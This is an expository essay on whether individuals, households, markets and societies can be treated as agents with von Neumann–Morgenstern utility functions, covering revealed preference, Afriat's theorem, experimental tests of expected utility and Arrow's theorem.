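# Whether humans, organisations and societies can be defined as agents with utility functions

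## What the question asks and what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. A von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function also determines what the decision-maker will choose when the outcome is uncertain. Economists and philosophers mostly apply the idea to individual people. Whether it applies more widely depends on how we define "agent" and "optimisation process". An agent is, roughly, a system whose goals explain its behaviour, and an optimisation process is one that tends to bring about outcomes high in some ranking. The question is whether either term has a definition under which a person, a firm, a society or humankind as a whole counts as having a vNM utility function.

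A woman turns down a better-paid job to stay near her parents. A firm closes one factory and opens another abroad. A country signs a trade treaty but stays out of a military alliance. Humankind wiped out smallpox and still burns coal. People describe all four as preferring some things to others, but their grounds for saying so differ. The woman weighed the two jobs herself. The firm's directors voted, perhaps for different reasons, and the treaty went through several ministries and a parliament. Nobody decided that humankind should burn coal, which is the combined result of what billions of households, companies and governments each did.

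In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that a person may be unable to say which of two things he prefers, or even that he likes them equally. They considered how often this happens, "both for individuals and for organizations", a question of fact that deserved more study, though they made an exception for the entrepreneur, who can reckon everything in money. They were more doubtful about whole societies. An economy under "a single will", like Robinson Crusoe's, has one quantity to maximise. In an economy of several people, each tries to maximise his own but controls only some of what his result depends on. They argued that "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number", taken literally, contradicts itself, because different people's functions generally peak at different points. A weighted average of the functions would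 make sense, but someone would have to state the weights.

The disagreement continues in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one speaker holds that collections of agents do not in general act like an agent, and another contests his reasons.

### Preferences, outcomes and the four axioms

A preference is an agent's ranking of two options, either with one as better than the other or with both as equally good. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described fully enough to include whatever matters to the agent. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability, such as "rain with probability 0.3, otherwise sun". A certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The possible results of a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

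The theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries.

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A traveller offered a week in Rome or a week in Oslo has a favourite or does not mind which.
- *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk.
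- *Continuity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, some probability p makes the agent indifferent between M for sure and a gamble that yields L with probability p and otherwise N. A commuter who would rather sit than stand, and rather stand than miss the train, would at some odds swap a sure standing place for a gamble between a seat and a missed train.
- *Independence.* If L is at least as good as M, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking as it was. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear also prefers "heads an apple, tails nothing" to "heads a pear, tails nothing".

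All four axioms are open to dispute. A sensible person might have no answer when asked whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, which would violate completeness. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The standard defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which a trader charges someone with circular preferences for each swap around the circle, until they hold what they started with. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars, though the same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. The economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in 1953 with a pair of choices that many people make and that together violate it.

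How much the completeness axiom requires depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. On that view, a person may fail to satisfy completeness because they have formed no judgement about how Rome compares with Oslo. Many economists instead use revealed preference, which is inferred from what someone chose when other options were available. Completeness then holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose something. Revealed preference is easier to apply to firms and countries because it doesn't require identifying a country's judgements. But it also makes completeness a weaker test, since no choice a country makes could violate it.

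### The theorem, with a worked example

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the result in its short modern form. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ≥ q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …

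where L gives the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and M gives them the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Each side is the expected utility of a lottery: the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with the probabilities as weights. The converse holds too, so anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

Suppose that a job-seeker prefers a post in her home town (A) to a post in the capital (B), and prefers either post to having no job (C). She is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) is also 0.7.

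We can predict several of her other choices from that one answer. She will take B over an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.5, but she will give up B for a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C. An even chance of B or C is worth 0.35, so she would trade it for a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C. If she chooses differently, she has broken an axiom, changed her mind, or cared about something that the descriptions of A, B and C left out.

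Her ranking alone would not have been enough to predict any of this. She would also rank the options A, B, C if u(B) were 0.2, but she would then choose an even chance of A or C over B.

The proof generalises what the example does with B. Completeness and transitivity allow the outcomes to be ranked from best to worst. Continuity ensures that, for each outcome, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing an outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how good the agent finds the lottery. In the even chance of B or C, replacing B with a 0.7 chance of A and otherwise C leaves a 0.35 chance of A and otherwise C. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the agent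 prefers the larger chance of the best. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms looks different from the textbook four. For instance, it states explicitly that a two-stage gamble is worth the same as a single gamble with the combined probabilities, which the proof needs.

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences. With 10u + 20, the job-seeker's utilities for A, B and C become 30, 27 and 20. The even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 25, so she still takes B. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

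The ratio between differences in utility stays the same under every change of scale. The step from C up to B is seven thirds of the step from B up to A on either scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a simple test for comparing such differences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a coin toss that gives him either tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, his preference for coffee over milk is larger than his preference for tea over coffee.

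The theorem gives no way to compare how strongly two people prefer something. Two holidaymakers may rank every lottery identically even though one would be delighted with the top option and the other finds it only the least bad. Adding up the utilities of a firm's directors or a country's citizens therefore requires a further assumption about how one person's utility compares with another's.

### What the theorem leaves out

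The theorem starts from preferences over all lotteries. Even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries, while an observer sees only a handful of actions. In the example, a single indifference fixed u(B) only because we had already assumed the axioms; her answer did not show that she obeys them. An observer can ask a person more questions, but it is hard to say who would answer for a country, and harder for humankind.

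A description that fits all the behaviour an observer has seen can fail in a new situation. A thermostat connected to a heater acts as though it prefers a room at 20 degrees to a colder one. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still, so "prefers 20 degrees" no longer describes its behaviour.

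The theorem establishes that preferences satisfying its four axioms can be represented by a utility function, in the sense that the agent acts as if it were maximising one. This does not guarantee that the agent contains a utility function, nor does containing one guarantee that the agent acts as if it were maximising one. A printed table that lists which of two lotteries to take, for every pair that will ever come up, could satisfy all four axioms without containing any utilities. A chess program does have a scoring function in its code, but when it runs short of time it may play moves that do not maximise that score. Its revealed utility function, the one an observer would infer from its moves, may then differ from the function in the code. Similarly, a firm may have a profit target in its accounts but make decisions that serve something else, such as growth or the comfort of its managers.

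*Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several meanings of "utility function", including what a particular person ultimately cares about and a function that a program uses to optimise, and warns that people often confuse them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed little about what utility is. They wrote that they had practically defined it as the thing whose mathematical expectation one can legitimately calculate.

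Decision theorists still disagree about whether a utility function is more than a representation of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts psychological realists, for whom utility corresponds to something real such as strength of desire, with formalists, for whom it is a convenient way of writing preferences down. The choice matters a good deal for groups, because a realist who credits humankind with a utility function has to say what has the desires, while a formalist needs only a coherent set of preferences. Even so, a list of things that humankind has done is not enough to establish such a set.

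### Four things a definition must supply

Any definition that gives a system a vNM utility function has to specify four things: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which options it had, which outcomes it ranks, and how it trades those outcomes off under risk. The theorem takes all four as given. For a person, everyday speech implicitly settles most of them. For a firm or a society, someone has to choose them, and that choice can affect whether the system counts as having a utility function.

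The boundary is less obvious than it looks even for one person. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Moving the boundary can also change which policy (which rule for acting in each situation) comes out as the best one. A country might mean its cabinet, its civil service or its whole population, and a treaty that serves the cabinet's aims well may serve the population's badly. Humankind has its own version of the problem, since somebody must say whether people not yet born belong to it. Abel and colleagues conclude that any attribution of agency rests on commitments whose choice is arbitrary. I would not go quite that far from

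 their examples alone: they show that several boundaries are workable, and some workable boundaries may still predict a system's behaviour better than others, a standard that the paper itself mentions as a candidate for choosing between them.

An action reveals a preference only relative to something else the system could have done. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball did not prefer to fall, because it had no alternative. Options are harder to define for groups, because what each member could do separately may not be something the group could choose. Every driver in a city could have taken the bus this morning, but nobody could choose that everyone would, so it is unclear whether the city rejected this outcome. Counting every physically possible course of events as an option would imply that humankind rejects peace and clean air every day, while counting only what some person or body could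 have decided would imply that humankind as a whole has hardly chosen anything.

An observer who can describe outcomes freely can make any behaviour fit a utility function. Suppose a guest picks an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. The choices look circular, but they satisfy transitivity if someone relabels the last outcome "a pear, when the alternative was an apple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that expected utility theory, interpreted this loosely, is vacuous as a standard of rationality. Abel and colleagues apply the same point to a rock, which one may describe as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A function that gives every outcome the value zero also fits any behaviour, and the actual history of the world maximises the function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to every other.

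One response is to restrict the descriptions, by asking for a simple account of the agent's preferences overall or by ruling out distinctions that no agent could reasonably care about. The other is to accept that the theory is a scheme for organising what an agent wants and believes, and that it fits every agent. Someone who asks whether humankind has a utility function needs the restriction, because under the second response both humankind and the rock have one.

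Numbers that record only a ranking of outcomes do not determine choices that involve risk. Two firms that both prefer more profit to less are offered an even chance of doubling this year's profit or losing all of it. One accepts and the other refuses, so they have different vNM utility functions even though they rank the sure outcomes identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble seems better.

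Outside casinos and laboratories, choices rarely come with stated probabilities, so what an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences can determine both a probability function and a utility function, but his theorem requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its goals using behaviour alone, even in principle, because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. For example, a country that goes to war and loses may have valued victory enough to accept poor odds, or its leaders may have thought the odds were good.

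## Testing the choices of people, households and markets, from 1938

An observer who wants to infer preferences from behaviour has to know what else the agent could have done. Shopping is one of the few settings where this is clear, because a shopper's options are all the bundles of goods she can afford at the posted prices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building consumer theory on such data alone. A shopper who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson's condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never also buys the second bundle when she could have afforded the first.

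Suppose a household buys only bread and rice. In the first week bread costs 1 a kilo and rice costs 2, and the household buys 2 kilos of bread and 4 of rice. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 kilos of bread and 2 of rice. It spends 10 each week, when the other week's bundle would have cost only 8. The household therefore revealed a preference for the first bundle over the second in the first week, and the opposite preference in the second. If it always prefers more food to less, no single utility function fits both purchases.

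### From pairs of purchases to Afriat's theorem

With only two goods, any inconsistency shows up in some pair of purchases like this one, but with three goods it may not. Suppose a shopper has 2 to spend on each trip. She buys a kilo of bread when bread costs 2, rice 1 and potatoes 3. She buys a kilo of rice when rice costs 2, potatoes 1 and bread 3, and a kilo of potatoes when potatoes cost 2, bread 1 and rice 3. She has revealed a preference for bread over rice, rice over potatoes and potatoes over bread, yet no two of her purchases contradict each other. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out such circles, whatever their length.

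Houthakker's proof assumed knowledge of what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, which no observer has. Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published as a journal article in 1967, required only a finite list of purchases. On occasion t, the consumer faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ, and pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle xₛ would have cost at those prices. She reveals that she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and that she likes it more if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ, since she could then have bought xₛ and kept some money.

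Comparisons of this kind can form chains. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no chain containing a strict comparison leads back to its starting point. Unlike Houthakker's axiom, it allows for ties, so a shopper who is indifferent between two bundles of equal cost may buy either. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states Afriat's theorem that a set of purchases could have come from a consumer maximising a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

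The theorem also supplies a recipe for finding the function, which amounts to solving a finite system of linear inequalities. The task is to find a number Uₜ for each bundle and a positive number λₜ for each occasion such that, for every pair of purchases,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here Uₜ is the utility of the bundle, and λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For the household, the expression in brackets is 8 − 10 = −2 whichever bundle comes first. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no values of Uₜ and λₜ work.

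When the numbers Uₜ and λₜ exist, the utility of any bundle x can be defined as the smallest of the values Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ). This function is concave, meaning that a blend of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. Whenever some increasing function fits a consumer's purchases at fixed prices, a concave one fits too, so those purchases can't show whether a consumer who passes the test really has this taste for variety.

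### Measuring how far choices fall short

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and nearly everyone who makes many choices violates it at least once. Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious the violations are, for production in 1972 and for consumers in 1973. It counts xₜ as preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the consumer spent on xₜ. The index is the highest e up to which the choices are consistent. The household's index is 0.8, because its choices contradict each other at any higher fraction, while at exactly 0.8 the two bundles tie.

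In an early version of *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) explain that an index of 0.95 means some utility function exists under which the person never wastes more than 5 per cent of her money, and none exists under which she always wastes appreciably less. The waste may come from limited ability, or from a sensible decision that a perfect choice isn't worth the effort. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) mentions a more psychological reading, that the consumer cannot tell similar bundles apart.

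*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even for choices that fail GARP, when a comparison rests on two bundles costing exactly the same. Suppose bread and rice both cost 1 a kilo, and a shopper buys 1 kilo of bread and 3 of rice. When the price of bread rises to 2, she buys 3 kilos of bread and 1 of rice for 7, though her earlier bundle would have cost 5. Both bundles cost 4 at the first prices, so her choices contradict each other. But shrinking the first budget even slightly removes the contradiction, so her index is 1.

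Even so, Afriat's index has become the most common measure of consistency, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). One alternative, the Houtman–Maks index, depends on how many choices an observer would have to discard to make the rest consistent. Another, the money pump index, depends on how much money a trader could extract from someone by exploiting the inconsistencies. Some alternatives are hard to compute for large data sets.

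A high score means little if the person had few chances to make contradictory choices. A shopper who picked a point at random on each of the household's two budget lines would contradict himself only one time in nine. Researchers therefore compare real participants with simulated random choosers, a method Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987. When Polisson and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers with 50 budgets each, hardly any reached an index of 0.9.

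### Consistent members in an inconsistent household

Now suppose the household consists of two people, Anna and Ben, who each have 5 to spend every week. In the first week Anna buys 2.5 kilos of rice and no bread, and Ben buys 2 kilos of bread and 1.5 of rice. In the second week Anna buys 1.5 kilos of bread and 2 of rice, and Ben buys 2.5 kilos of bread and no rice. Together they buy 2 kilos of bread and 4 of rice in the first week, and 4 of bread and 2 of rice in the second, which are the totals that contradict each other.

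Anna's choices do not contradict each other. In the second week her earlier bundle would have cost 2.5, which she could afford, so she revealed a preference for the later one. In the first week the later bundle would have cost 5.5, more than she had, so her choice that week did not reveal the opposite preference. Afriat's recipe gives her a utility function equal to the smaller of 5b + 10r − 25 and 2b + r − 2.5, where b is kilos of bread and r is kilos of rice. Her first bundle has a utility of 0 and her second a utility of 2.5, and each is the best she could afford that week. Swapping b and r gives a function for Ben.

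The trouble arises because Anna and Ben each buy less of their favourite food when it gets cheaper. When rice is expensive, Anna spends all her money on it and gets 2.5 kilos. When its price halves, the same amount would take only half her money, but she cuts back slightly to 2 kilos and spends her remaining budget of 3 on bread. Ben does the same with bread and rice reversed, so the household buys more of whichever food costs more that week. A single shopper who bought this way would be contradicting herself. But neither Anna nor Ben made a mistake or changed their mind, so the household's index of 0.8 doesn't measure anyone's carelessness.

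Members' mistakes can also cancel out. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that if many people each picked a random point on the same budget line, their average purchase would lie near the midpoint. The crowd would then spend about half its money on each good whatever the prices, like a single consumer who maximised the quantity of bread multiplied by the quantity of rice. So a group can pass the test even if its members would fail it, and the reverse can also happen.

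### Attitudes to risk and the Allais paradox

Shopping data establish only a ranking of bundles. Anna's purchases don't show whether she would give up 2 kilos of rice for an even chance of 5 kilos or none, so testing for a vNM utility function requires choices that involve risk.

Maurice Allais based his 1953 objection to the independence axiom on two such choices. In the best-known version, people first choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second.

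If these people maximised expected utility, the first choice would imply

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

or, after subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides, 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). The second choice would imply

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

which simplifies to 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100), the exact opposite. In the first choice both options contain an 89 per cent chance of 100 million. The second choice replaces it with nothing on both sides, and by the independence axiom a change common to both sides should make no difference.

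Allais thought the pattern reasonable and used it to argue about what rationality requires. From the late 1970s, decision theorists mostly used it as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. Someone who chooses this way may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, and may always act on it. She would then have a utility function over lotteries, but no vNM utility function.

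Theorists responded with models that relax independence and keep the other conditions. The best known is rank-dependent utility, in which a person distorts the stated probabilities according to how each outcome ranks among the others. Most of these models, like expected utility theory, assume that people respect *stochastic dominance*, meaning that they never pick a gamble when another on offer gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some.

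### Experiments on individuals

Experimenters can present gambles as purchases from a budget, so that Afriat's methods apply. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget of points between two accounts by clicking on a line on a screen. The slope of the line, and so the price of a point in each account, changed each round. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance, so putting everything into the cheaper one was risky, while holding equal numbers of points in both was safe. At the end, the experimenters paid each participant for one random round, at 25 cents a point.

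The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. In an earlier, similar experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch adults, Choi and colleagues found lower scores for participants who had low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), had less education (2.6) or were older (5.1).

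They also found, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth where the person in charge of the family finances scored one standard deviation higher. The estimate is imprecise, since the main comparison covers only 517 households, and it is a correlation. But it suggests that the index reflects something about how people handle money outside the experiment.

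Someone who put every point into the first account in every round would get a perfect score of 1, because the choices maximise the utility function "points in the first account". Yet in many rounds this person would be buying points in the more expensive account when the cheaper one was just as likely to pay. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the money and the chances of getting it should be as happy with the mirror image as with the original. On the combined data, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

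Neither score tests expected utility. The obstacle is that one choice from a budget line implies infinitely many comparisons, one with each bundle the person could have bought instead. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in the published version of their paper, overcame it by proving that a finite grid of bundles is enough. Suppose that a participant chose payoffs of (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets, where the first number is what she gets if the first account pays. The grid then contains only the amounts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If (1, 6) was within the first budget, a utility function for money must satisfy

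π₁u(2) + π₂u(4) > π₁u(1) + π₂u(6),

where π₁ and π₂ are the chances of the two accounts. With one such inequality for each affordable point on the grid, a computer can check whether any increasing u satisfies them all. The method doesn't assume a formula for u, so a failure can't be the fault of a badly chosen one.

Polisson and colleagues applied the test to 93 Berkeley students who had each made 50 choices. Only 16 students satisfied GARP exactly, and only 2 satisfied expected utility. At an index of 0.9, GARP fitted 75 students, and expected utility fitted 48 of those (64 per cent). At 0.95, the numbers were 61 and 30. In the Dutch data, almost 60 per cent passed GARP at 0.9, and about half of those were also consistent with expected utility. The result depended on the odds. Among the 46 students whose two accounts had chances of one third and two thirds, expected utility fitted 18 at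 0.9, and rank-dependent utility fitted 33.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, set a harder test, with three equally likely accounts instead of two. Their 168 participants, students at Berkeley and UCLA, made 50 choices each. They computed three indices for each student, measuring how closely the choices fit maximising any increasing utility function, one that respects stochastic dominance, and expected utility. The table compares the shares of students who reached 0.95 on each index with those in the two-account experiment.

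| | Any increasing utility function | A function that respects dominance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polisson and colleagues: 93 students, two accounts | 66% | 53% | 32% |
| Dembo and colleagues: 168 students, three accounts | 63% | 28% | 16% |

The biggest drop in the second row comes before independence is added. For 85 per cent of the students, the gap between perfect consistency and the dominance index was larger than the further gap to expected utility, and for 65 of the 168 there was no further gap. Relaxing independence as Allais's followers proposed would therefore explain little of these students' inconsistency, since most of it comes from violating conditions that the rival theories share with expected utility. This doesn't refute Allais, because his questions compare a certain outcome with a gamble and involve very small probabilities, and the experiment wasn't designed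 to test either feature.

With three accounts, Dembo and colleagues could also look for circular preferences, as in the bread, rice and potatoes example. They found no student whose contradictions were all circular, because everyone who violated GARP also reversed a preference between some pair of bundles, which no stable ranking allows, even an intransitive one.

It is harder to say how strongly passing the test supports expected utility. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected dominance perfectly but otherwise chose at random. More than 80 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, but just over 20 per cent did with three. Polisson and colleagues had simulated people who respected dominance only approximately, and at most 13 per cent of them passed at the same level with two accounts. Because the difficulty of the two-account test depends on which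 kind of random chooser is simulated, the three-account results are the safer guide.

A utility function that fits past choices may also predict new ones badly. In Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill's experiment, published in 2018, 207 students divided budgets and then each made nine choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Polisson and colleagues used the budget choices to predict the later ones. Using rank-dependent utility without any set formula, they could make a definite prediction for only 78 of the 1,863 choices, and 48 were right. With a standard formula for u, they could predict every choice, but only 56 per cent of these predictions were right. The choices were unusually hard to predict because the experimenters had picked the gambles so that two ways of fitting the formula would give different predictions.

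Almost no participant in these experiments satisfied the vNM axioms exactly, so a group shouldn't have to satisfy them exactly to count as having a vNM utility function. It is fairer to ask how much error must be allowed for a single function to fit, and whether a description with several agents would fit better.

### Households, couples and teams

Economists long treated a household as one consumer, an approach called the unitary model. In the *collective model*, each member has a utility function, and economists assume only that the household's decisions are Pareto efficient, meaning that no available alternative would be better for one member and at least as good for the others. Anna and Ben fit this model, since each spends their own half of the money as well as they can. They would also fit the unitary model if, instead of splitting the money equally whatever the prices, they kept redistributing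 it to maximise one fixed function of their two utilities, as Samuelson showed for families in 1956.

In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori showed how to distinguish the models using spending data. Economists estimate how demand for each good responds to the price of every other good, after compensating the buyer for the change in purchasing power. If the purchases maximise a single utility function, these responses are symmetric. A rise in the price of bread changes purchases of rice exactly as much as the same rise in the price of rice changes purchases of bread. In a two-person household, the table of responses may depart from symmetry, but only by a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This extra term reflects how prices shift the balance of power between the two members. In Canadian data, Browning and Chiappori found symmetry among single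 people but not among couples, whose spending did satisfy the weaker condition.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, derived conditions for testing the model that are similar to GARP and need only prices and the household's total purchases. They allowed for goods that both partners share, such as heating, and for one partner's consumption affecting the other, as smoking does. They also worked out the smallest number of goods and purchases with which an observer could reject the model. Two purchases are not enough, because one partner might get their way in the first week and the other in the second. Each then needs a utility function that fits only one purchase, and any purchase fits some function. Similarly, a group with as many members as purchases can never fail the test, so testing the collective model on a whole society would need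 either a very long record or further assumptions about who decides.

Some of those assumptions cannot be tested with any such data. In *An Afriat Theorem for the collective model of household consumption* (2008), the same three economists show that totals can reveal whether the members' utility functions are concave, but not whether the members consume goods privately or share them. For a single consumer, Afriat's theorem shows that concavity is untestable. Their later paper, *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), turned the theory into practical tests, including tests of special cases with more definite assumptions about sharing.

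These tests concern everyday household spending, and a couple that passes the unitary test has shown only that it has a ranking of options, not that it maximises expected utility. In 2005, Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro asked established couples to choose between gambles, sometimes separately and sometimes together. The joint choices departed from expected utility in the same ways as individual ones, including the pattern that Allais described, which violates independence. They also tended to be more cautious. In 2007, Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues similarly found that teams of three were no closer to expected utility than individuals, although the teams earned more on average for the risk they took.

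### Whole markets

The buyers and sellers in a market make no joint decision. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how far consistent choices by individuals constrain the market as a whole. They studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. When every person maximises a well-behaved utility function, total excess demand changes continuously with prices and stays the same if all prices double. Its total value is also zero at any prices, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

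The three economists proved that nothing else follows, as long as no price comes too close to zero. For any function with those properties, one can construct an economy of utility-maximising people, with no more people than goods, whose excess demand is that function. Market demand can therefore violate the weak axiom to any degree, even though each person's demand always satisfies it. A market may still behave like one consumer under special conditions, for example if everyone would divide an extra unit of income among the goods in the same way, however rich they are. That depends on people's tastes, and their rationality doesn't guarantee it.

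Hal Varian, who gave GARP its name in 1982, found that American consumption in the decades after the Second World War satisfied it, as if one person had chosen everything the country bought. But incomes had risen so steadily that each year's budget could usually buy anything the country could have afforded the year before. Buying a bundle that was unaffordable a year earlier cannot contradict the choice made then, so few violations were possible.

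The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu results apply when an observer sees only prices and totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if the observer also knows each person's income, some combinations of prices, incomes and total supply are incompatible with any economy of utility-maximising consumers. This tests whether the individual consumers maximise utility, though, and a market can pass even when its total purchases fit no single utility function.

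## Combining the members' utility functions into one, from 1951

Tests on households and markets start with what a group bought. Economists have also taken the members' preferences as known and looked for a rule that combines them into one set of preferences for the group. They call this aggregation, and the most familiar rule is majority voting.

Suppose a village council of three can afford only one of a park, a library and a swimming pool. Ada ranks them park, library, pool; Bram ranks them library, pool, park; and Cleo ranks them pool, park, library. A majority then prefers the park to the library (Ada and Cleo), the library to the pool (Ada and Bram), and the pool to the park (Bram and Cleo). Whichever the council chooses, a majority prefers something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Majority voting here gives the council intransitive preferences, which no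 utility function can represent, even though each member's preferences are transitive.

### Arrow's theorem and Buchanan's objection

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that switching to another voting rule does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the result in its modern form. A rule takes each member's ranking of the options, ties allowed, and produces a ranking for the group. If there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

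- It works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks x and y depends only on how the members rank those two. (This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which has little to do with the vNM independence axiom.)
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.

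Majority voting fails the second condition. A points system, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, meets the second condition but fails the fourth. In the village, all three projects get 3 points. Suppose Ada then moves the library above the park, Bram moves it to the bottom of his list and Cleo moves it to the top of hers. Bram and Cleo still prefer the pool to the park, and Ada still prefers the park. But the pool now has 3 points and the park 2, so the group's ranking of those two has changed although no member's has.

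Arrow allowed his rules to use only rankings. He knew that one member might care much more than another, but he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had wrongly required collective choice to be rational in the way individual choice can be. Buchanan argued that a society has no purposes of its own, so it can be neither rational nor irrational, and a voting cycle is not a defect in it. He wrote that voting and markets rest on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". The blogger DBx (2017) uses this line in *Quotation of the Day* to argue that there is no "will of the people" for an election to discover. Buchanan even saw some good in cycles, because they keep any one majority from getting its way permanently. He and Gordon Tullock returned to the subject in 1962, in a chapter now online as Econlib's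 *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*. They argued that group decisions result from putting separate choices through an agreed rule, and that nobody has reason to expect or want the results to be orderly.

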